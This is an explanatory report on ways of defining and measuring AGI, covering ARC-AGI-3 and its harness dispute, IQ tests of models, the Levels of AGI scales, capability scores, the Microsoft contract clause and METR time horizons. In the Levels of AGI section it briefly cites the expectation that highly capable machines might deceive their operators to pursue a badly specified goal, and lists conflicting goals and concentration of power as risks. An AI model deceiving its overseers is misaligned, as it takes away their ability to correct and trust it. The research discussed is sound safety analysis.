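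ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to find out by experiment what the keys do and how to win, because it gets no instructions. It then has to use what it has learned on later levels, which are harder and count more toward the score.

The score depends on the number of moves. If a person needs 10 moves to finish a level and a machine needs 20, the machine gets (10 ÷ 20)² = 25 per cent for that level. If it needs 100 moves, it gets 1 per cent. This score is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of correct answers, because a player that finds the solution by chance after hundreds of tries gets almost no credit.

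Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten finished each one. The standard for each level is roughly the median result among those who completed it, so people who got stuck do not lower it. A machine that meets this standard therefore does better than the typical person tested.

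When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 0.5 per cent, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for the next two models. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent two weeks later. On 3 September, less than six months after the launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9 per cent. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels.

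### One model, two scores

The same article gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7 per cent. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. In the foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes after each move. OpenAI's own version also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

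OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent with the two settings. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score, and Faisal gives the figures for two later models.

| Model | Standard harness | Company's own harness or settings |
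|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Chollet said that companies may use general settings available to any customer, as long as they report the settings and the cost, but may not use harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. This seems right, because a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a move ago, and a test that removed that memory would measure something else.

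But the choice of harness can change which model comes out ahead. GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 100 to 97.7 per cent in the foundation's general table, while Fable leads by 81.2 to 70.3 in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the earlier model's 7.8, which came from a different harness. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7, which is still a very large gain.

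Astra's run in OpenAI's harness got the better result and cost less. It cost about $19,000, or $342 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $26,000, or some $475 a game, in the standard harness.

### Learning, search or training

Brute-force search is a poor explanation of the ARC-AGI-3 scores. A machine that tried every key in every position would use far more moves than a person, and Astra used fewer. It could still have searched heavily between moves, since the foundation does not count internal reasoning as moves. But TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", so long deliberation was not essential. The foundation also observed that Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact shorthand and used them to plan, which looks much like learning the game.

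Targeted training is harder to rule out. The games in the test were secret, and the foundation made them deliberately different from the 25 it had published, so Astra can't have memorised them. But it could have practised on thousands of other games with unexplained rules and become good at that kind of game in particular. We could check by looking at what OpenAI trained the model on, or by giving it unfamiliar tasks of a quite different kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more general worry that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that produces the right grid in the original puzzles has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks.

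Some critics would say that the test was unfair to machines. People see the grids as pictures, while language models have usually received them as rows of numbers, and few people would spot a symmetrical pattern in a list of 900 digits. Cognizant's result gives this objection some support, because its small model owed part of its success to a design that preserved the two-dimensional layout. The foundation answers with an experiment on one of its games, in which Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent when researchers supplied a hand-made strategy, so the model could evidently read the screen in that game. In another game it scored 0 with or without the help, so the experiment doesn't show that it could read the screen in every game.

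A deeper problem with the comparison is that Chollet's definition divides by everything the learner knew and experienced beforehand, while the test counts only what happens after the game begins. The people in San Francisco had decades of experience handling objects and, in many cases, playing video games, and the models had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If we counted all of this, the machines might still come out far less efficient than people. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 means that a machine learns new games of this type in as few moves as a person does, which by Chollet's own definition is not enough to show that it is as intelligent.

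### When nobody can write a harder test

Commenting on o3 in 2024, Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The foundation therefore treats the gap between machines and people as "definitionally a moving target" and expects to write a new test each time machines beat the old one.

This makes the rewriting less suspicious. The foundation said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change the rules after losing. The criterion also has advantages over a fixed exam. Developers can't train for a test that doesn't exist yet, and anyone can refute a claim of AGI by producing one easy task that the machine fails. The public can also play some of the games and judge how easy they are.

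This definition works badly as a public threshold because nobody can observe that no such task exists. We can only observe that the people looking for one have failed, which depends on how hard they looked and how much money they had. The foundation set up its own game studio to make ARC-AGI-3, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it had spent six months on the games before their release was due. Astra then surpassed the human standard within six months of the launch. A government could declare that AGI has arrived once a well-funded team has searched for a year without success, but the declaration would come a year late.

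A machine can also become formidable long before it passes ARC-AGI. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July 2026, it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old mathematics problem. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI also credited it with carrying out the later stages of another model's training by itself. That is closer to what de Garis feared in 1990 than playing any game is, and a government waiting for machines to stop failing easy tasks would have ignored it.

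The next version may drop the criterion that tasks be easy for people. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test whether machines can create genuinely new ideas. Most people can't do that on demand, so the test will meet the criterion only if its designers find a form of invention that comes easily to almost everyone.

Even if a legislature wrote one version of the benchmark into law, for example by requiring a licence for any model that matches people on ARC-AGI-3, the need for a licence could depend on the harness used for testing. GPT-6 Astra would have needed one if tested in OpenAI's harness but not if tested in the foundation's.

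## Machines placed on human scales: ability tests and levels of AGI

De Garis expected robot owners to notice that the "IQ gap" between them and their machines was narrowing. Anyone can check this by giving a machine an IQ test, and people now do so routinely. By April 2025 a language model had scored above the human average on an unpublished test, so the gap had literally closed. Whether machines had caught up in intelligence depends on whether a scale built for people measures the same thing in a machine.

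### What an IQ score means

In 1912 the psychologist William Stern defined the intelligence quotient as mental age divided by actual age, as *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recounts. Testers multiplied the result by 100, so an eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old scored 125. The ratio does not work for adults, because a typical 50-year-old does no better on the tests than a typical 25-year-old.

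Modern IQ scores are ranks instead. The publisher gives the test to a large sample of people and converts their results to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. If scores follow the usual bell curve, they correspond to these ranks:

| IQ | Share of people who score lower | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 84% | 1 in 6 |
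| 130 | 97.7% | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 99.87% | 1 in 740 |

Too few people score at the top of the IQ scale to rank anyone against. A test publisher who samples 2,200 people should expect about three of them to reach 145, so distinctions above that level are mostly guesswork. The highest score among the eight billion people alive would be about 195. A machine that beat all of them would have no meaningful IQ, so an IQ gap can exist only while machines are within the human range. De Garis expected the alarm to begin in that range, but his godlike artilects would be above the scale.

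### The machines' scores

TrackingAI, a website that compares language models, gives them two IQ tests. One is Mensa Norway's public test of 35 visual puzzles. The other is unpublished, so that its questions are less likely to appear in the models' training data. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the unpublished test, the first model to score above 130. Claude Fable 5 scored exactly 130.

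The two tests can give very different results. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, o3 scored 136 on the public test in April 2025 but 116 on the unpublished one. About one person in 120 scores 136 or more, and about one in seven scores 116 or more. The unpublished test may be harder, but o3 also likely saw the Mensa puzzles, or discussions of them, during training.

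The way the examiner presents the puzzles matters even more. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), TrackingAI shows the pictures to models that can process images and describes them in words to the others. If a model refuses to answer, the examiner may repeat the question up to ten times. In the April 2026 results that Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 with pictures and 73 with words. Among people, only one in 740 scores above 145, while 96 per cent score above 73. The 73 may reflect a testing fault, since the closely related GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 133 with words. But Claude Opus 4.6 had a large gap in the opposite direction, scoring 130 with words and 82 with pictures.

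VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reported that another site, AI IQ, estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro's IQ at about 131. TrackingAI's Mensa ranking gave it 141. A law that applied to machines with an IQ above 135 would have to specify which site's score to use.

Even a consistent score might mean something different for a machine. A person's IQ helps predict how well she will do at other mental work. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that this inference relies on assumptions that hold for people, such as that the test-taker has not memorised large parts of the internet.

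Mitchell gives a school arithmetic problem as an example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, regardless of the kiwis' size. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made several models do much worse on problems they could otherwise solve. If an adult could do the sum, we would not think to check whether she could still do it when told that some of the kiwis were small.

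Clinical psychologists have tried a more thorough test than Mensa's. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) scored models on parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which samples abilities including vocabulary, general knowledge, visual reasoning and memory for digits. The researchers left out several parts, such as one in which people copy patterns with physical blocks, so they could not calculate a processing speed score. A model's result is therefore not a full Wechsler IQ, although it is based on norms from the same people as the full test.

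Comparisons with people are even weaker when few people take the test. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which tests reasoning with detective stories, put GPT-5 at the 98th human percentile by fitting a bell curve to the scores of five players. GPT-5 beat all five by a wide margin, but five scores are too few to show how the top 2% of people would do.

### A common factor

Early in the 20th century, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because of a common factor, which he called *g*. If a common factor also underlies AI models' results, a single score could predict how a model would do on untested tasks.

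*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence from Ilić and Gignac that the abilities of language models are interrelated, and that many of them rise with the compute used in the main stage of training. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score. GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scores about 162. These scores look like IQs but are not based on human norms.

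Correlations like these do not show that one underlying ability produces the rest. If we compared cars built between 1920 and 2020, the faster ones would also be safer and quieter, because engineers improved all three over the century. No single part of a car makes it fast, safe and quiet. Companies likewise improve their models at many tasks at once by using more data and compute. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes the general point, about the statistical method behind *g*, that a common cause is only one of several explanations that fit the same correlations. A better test would be whether the correlations remained among models trained with equal compute.

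Scores on individual tests can also differ greatly from what a common factor would predict. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, the player sorts cards by a hidden rule, is told only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. In the easy version used in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 worked out all six rules, while Grok 4.1 Fast averaged one.

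### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed comparing machines with skilled people instead of the general public. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, they reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and concluded that a good one should cover both performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it does that well.

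| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small online jobs for a computer system |
| 1. Emerging | Unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
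| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

In a 2025 revision, Morris and her colleagues renamed the virtuoso level "exceptional". They think "competent AGI" is closest to what most people have meant by AGI, and expect that reaching it may bring rapid social change.

These standards are much higher than they look because they compare machines with skilled adults, not all adults. Suppose that one adult in a hundred can program. The median programmer is then better than the 99 per cent who cannot program and half of those who can, which puts her at the 99.5th percentile of all adults. She would score nearly 139 on an IQ-style scale for programming, but would only be rated "competent" by these standards.

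A general system has to meet the standard on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues declined to say how many that is. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people have gaps too. They also left open which tasks should count, and proposed a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding new ones. The levels therefore provide terms for describing systems but no test for classifying them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), objected to classifying systems as either narrow or general and proposed five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Their levels would separate a system that can do half of what an office worker does from one that can do nearly all of it.

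Morris and colleagues also devised a scale of autonomy, because a company can build a very capable system and still choose to keep a person in charge.

| Autonomy | Who does what | Capability likely to make it practical | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | None | None |
| 1. Tool | The person is in control and automates minor steps | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disrupted industries |
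| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI | Excessive trust, radicalisation, manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI | Emotional attachment to machines, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the person guides | Expert AGI | Mass unemployment |
| 5. Agent | The AI acts by itself | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Goals that conflict with ours, concentration of power |

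The two scales together come closer to locating a threshold of concern than a single score does. Below the expert level, Morris and colleagues expect most harm to come from people who misuse or misunderstand the systems. At the expert level, they expect machines to start replacing workers across many industries but to make fewer blunders than weaker systems do. They think existential risks are most likely to emerge at the virtuoso and superhuman levels, where a machine might deceive its operators to achieve a badly specified goal.

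This is later than de Garis's threshold, because he expects the public to become alarmed while the machines are still catching up with humans. It also relies on abilities improving more or less together. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they may not, and give the example of a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Such a system could be dangerous while its overall rating was still "emerging".

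Developers can also give a system a degree of autonomy before it reaches the level that makes that autonomy safe. By early 2026, companies were selling coding agents that could write and repair software on their own once a user had set the task, although it was far from clear that any system had reached the virtuoso level.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 DeepMind proposed a way to fill in the missing test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides the mind into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Shane Legg, a co-author, had tried with Hutter two decades earlier to define intelligence without reference to people, but this proposal measures machines entirely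 by comparison with humans.

Testers would give a system many unpublished tasks for each of ten faculties. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report what share of those adults the system beats in each faculty. The result would be ten percentiles and no overall score.

Such a profile can set a higher standard than it seems to. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be

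(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024.

People who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share of people who meet the standard rises to 1 in 11. So a machine could fail this standard and still have a better profile than most of the people whose scores were used to set it.

Tools also complicate testing, because a history quiz tests a system's searching rather than its memory if the system can search the internet. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use, and would give the human participants the same tools. They admit that attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition lack good tests. They leave a system's *propensities*, such as how willing it is to take risks and how far it shares human values, for separate study. Obedience,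 de Garis's criterion in 1990, is also a propensity, so the profile leaves it out.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues did publish scores. Their paper, whose 33 authors include Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divided those abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results by finding which scores rise and fall together. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as mentally rotating a shape at the bottom.

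Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10 per cent.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
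| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Most of the gain came from school subjects, reasoning, vision and hearing. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories, such as the events of a film the user had shown it the previous weekend. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 per cent within a year was unlikely.

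An average can hide a gap like this. Take a machine with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage:

(9 × 10%) + 0% = 90%.

A machine with full marks in every ability except long-term memory storage, where it has none, scores 90 per cent. So does a machine with nine-tenths of the marks in every ability. The first would reason brilliantly all day, but the next morning it would not remember what it had been working on, whom it had met or which mistakes people had corrected. The second would be a capable colleague with minor weaknesses everywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues call the first machine's deficit a form of "amnesia" and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

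Henry Molaison, an American, lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an IQ test, but he could not live independently. We would hesitate to say that he lacked general intelligence, yet he could not have worked as a project manager. A score of 90 per cent may fairly describe the intelligence of a mind with this kind of memory gap and still be a poor guide to what it can do.

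*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would prevent this, but a single zero would then reduce the overall score to zero. GPT-4, GPT-5 and the 90 per cent machine would all score the same as a machine with none of the ten abilities.

The weights are also open to dispute. Planning, tested with a complicated itinerary for a trip around Europe, is worth 1 per cent of the score, the same as "pointer fluency", tested by drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Weighting the ten broad abilities equally is a defensible way to reward breadth, but few people deciding whether a machine was dangerous would care as much about its skill with a mouse as about its ability to plan.

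The scores depend on the graders too. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for adapting to hidden rules and named the Wisconsin card-sorting test as an example, but GPT-5 later worked out every rule in the easy version when another group tested it. The two groups may have used different settings or versions of the test. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the definition does not say whether an ability counts if a machine shows it only when prompted. The paper also credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a company cannot drop the ones its model fails.

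It is harder to decide whether a workaround should count. A model without long-term memory can reread a huge record of earlier work each time it starts, and a model with unreliable recall can look facts up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and consider them brittle and expensive, especially for work that builds up over weeks. But people also keep diaries and use search engines. If a model with good notes does a month's work as well as a person, neither an employer nor a government worried about what the model might do has reason to care where its memories are stored.

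Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat AGI as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. They list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it, including "Pandemic AI", which can create a virus that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can attack power grids and banks. A machine might have either ability with an AGI score well below 100 per cent.

### Famous theorems and easy questions

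GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so no later achievement in the subject could raise a model's score, not even the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI published on 8 September 2026. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

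In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). He included the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that it contains a completely new construction.

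Two months later Google DeepMind introduced Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model, which came from a rival company, scored 92.4 per cent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Getting a question right every time is much harder than usually getting it right. A model that answers correctly 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 repetitions without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

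A machine can prove a theorem that specialists had failed to prove for decades and still fail at something easy. This is partly because errors do little harm in mathematical research. Thousands of agents can try bad ideas, as long as one produces a proof that a computer can check. A chatbot that gives a customer a single answer doesn't have the same chance to discard its mistakes.

This unevenness undermines the idea that people would see a gap closing. A robot owner would notice her machine's mistakes on the easy questions she asks all day, but she could not follow a proof about fluid flow. She might reasonably conclude that her machine was still rather stupid while similar machines were doing the work of the best mathematicians.

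### Has AI already reached the human level?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues in San Diego argue that it does. They use the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Johnson reports in a University of California article that they think people ask too much of machines. No individual knows everything, masters every field or makes revolutionary discoveries on demand, so they argue that none of these can be necessary for general intelligence.

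Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest is roughly what passing the Turing test requires. The next is expert performance, such as winning an olympiad gold medal and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

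They also answer the complaint that models make things up by saying that people have false memories and state them with confidence. They respond to the complaint that models need far more examples than a child by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a year. They cite Stephen Hawking, who did physics while almost completely paralysed, against the claim that intelligence requires a body.

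Several philosophers who discussed the article on the website Daily Nous found these replies too quick. In the comments on the site's post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it "anthropocentric bias" to demand the human ability to control a body. They could drop motor control from the list of cognitive tasks, but would need a reason that did not depend on what current machines lack. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that carries extra expectations.

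Tim Maudlin repeats Block's point that a giant look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence, and adds a better argument about evidence. In a grocery shop, we can tell at a glance that something is a fruit. If we knew that many skilled people had been making imitation fruit, we would want to look more closely, and this would not be prejudice against imitations. Similarly, we can infer intelligence from a person's conversation because we know that people have minds like our own. But we also know that engineers trained language models to produce text like ours, so the same conversation from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence.

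This reply is a serious objection when the evidence is a few minutes of conversation, but a weaker one when the evidence is a new proof. Imitation fruit looks right but does not nourish, whereas a computer-checked proof is correct whatever produced it. Maudlin could still deny that the machine understands the theorem, but not that it solved the problem.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that strong benchmark results do not show the flexibility and reliability that "general intelligence" originally meant. In an experiment they describe, people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The two often reached the same verdicts, so comparing verdicts alone would not have revealed how they differed. When there was little evidence, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models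 still gave firm answers.

Another of their arguments is now out of date. They dismissed early AI proofs as rapid recombinations of known techniques, some applied to problems that had stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. But the Unique Games Conjecture was famous and, according to Moshkovitz, needed a new idea. Their point about reliability has held up better, as the results on easy questions suggest.

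The two sides disagree less about what the machines can do than about which failures matter. A model that scores 57 per cent on one definition can count as generally intelligent on the other, since Chen and colleagues do not require a machine to retain memories from one day to the next. They also hold that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare language models to the oracle at Delphi, which spoke only when someone consulted it. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that a generally intelligent being must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Autonomy matters to de Garis's question even if intelligence does not require it, because a machine that only answers questions could hardly take control of the planet by itself, although the people who consulted it might. David Danks, one of Chen's colleagues, says that systems able to affect the world without a person in between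 raise many ethical and social questions.

Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* argues that a label is useful only if it helps us see the system it describes clearly. "AGI" does poorly by this standard in 2026, because someone told that a model is an AGI still doesn't know whether it can remember her name tomorrow.

### Who chooses the tasks?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that research cannot produce a single correct definition of intelligence, because calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and judges it to be good of its kind. Anyone who defines intelligence therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having. They think engineers often present these choices as technical ones.

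Their examples include whether to measure intelligence by economic value, and whether a machine has to think like a human or only get human results. They say "Levels of AGI" began as a search for neutral terms but then excluded physical tasks without explaining why. This is a little unfair, since Morris and colleagues note that robots lag behind other AI systems, and they count physical ability as adding to a system's generality without requiring it. But the lag is only a reason to expect physical skills later, and doesn't justify leaving them out of the definition. Under the paper's scheme, a machine could be superintelligent without being able to make a cup of coffee, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once proposed as a test of general intelligence.

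*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists many rival definitions, from "flexible and general" intelligence to outperforming the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. This disagreement does not make the whole enterprise arbitrary. Poverty lines also depend on judgements about what people need, and governments still count the poor. The judgements only have to be explicit and made by somebody with the authority to make them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the public to take part, and worry about leaving the judgements to large companies, which now write many of the definitions and build the machines that have to meet them.

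The right list of tasks also depends on what the definition is for. A government concerned about unemployment should include lifting boxes and caring for the elderly. A government concerned about attacks on its power grid can ignore both, along with poetry, musical judgement and most of the other abilities of a well-educated adult.

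## Work as the yardstick: task length and economic definitions

A government that doesn't want to choose the tasks itself can count the ones people pay for. A client who commissions a floor plan has decided it is worth having, and can judge the result without a theory of intelligence. Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to define intelligence, and now measure how much work a machine can do instead.

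Defining AGI by the work it can do is an older idea than language models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition that required machines to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The best-known version, in the charter OpenAI adopted in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

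The charter does not specify which year's work "most" refers to, or whether to count jobs, hours or wages. The year matters because the kinds of work people do change. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and machines now plough, reap and thresh far better than people do. Judged by the jobs of 1800, machines already do most of the valuable work. People don't call these machines AGI, partly because they usually have a driver, but also because workers moved into other jobs and the list of valuable work changed. If that keeps happening, machines could take over one kind of work after another without ever doing most of the valuable work of the time. Genewein and colleagues avoided a similar problem by fixing human technology at its 2010 level.

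### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, gave the term "AGI" legal consequences, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology lasted only until OpenAI achieved it. At first OpenAI could declare on its own that it had achieved AGI, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. The Decoder relayed a report by The Information that the companies had also agreed on a financial condition, which required the systems to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

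Profit is a poor measure of what a machine can do. If three companies built equally capable systems at the same time, they might cut prices until none of them made $100 billion. A company with no competitors could earn that much from a weaker product. The $100 billion condition makes more sense as protection for investors who wanted their money back before the contract changed.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI and Microsoft by denying it. OpenAI announced that under the new terms Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came sooner. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the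 end of 2030, whichever came first.

The panel never had to rule. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they removed the condition. Both companies had billions of dollars at stake in a workable definition of AGI, and they replaced it with fixed dates. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026) concludes that the AGI clause is gone.

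### How METR measures a time horizon

Developers soon build models that get nearly everything right on an ordinary benchmark, and scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR got round this by timing people on both easy and hard tasks, which put all the tasks on one scale. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent.

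METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It gives them much the same instructions and tools as the machine and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

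The machine then attempts every task, normally six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The last step, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is to fit the results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100 per cent success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

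Suppose the curve for some machine is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × (log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and 0.6 determines how steeply success falls with each doubling of length. Let the horizon be 60 minutes. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, so

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) ≈ 77%.

A 240-minute task is two doublings longer, so

P = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)) ≈ 23%.

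We can also use the formula to find the task length for a given success rate. This machine succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 18 seconds. Which of the machine's three figures matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 50 per cent success rate is enough for a thief who can try a hundred times, but not for a hospital. METR publishes horizons at 50 and 80 per cent but not at 99, because measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

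The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, though people often take it for the time a machine can work by itself. Machines usually finish several times faster than a person would. The 50 per cent rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success can differ greatly from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

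### From thirty seconds to more than twelve hours

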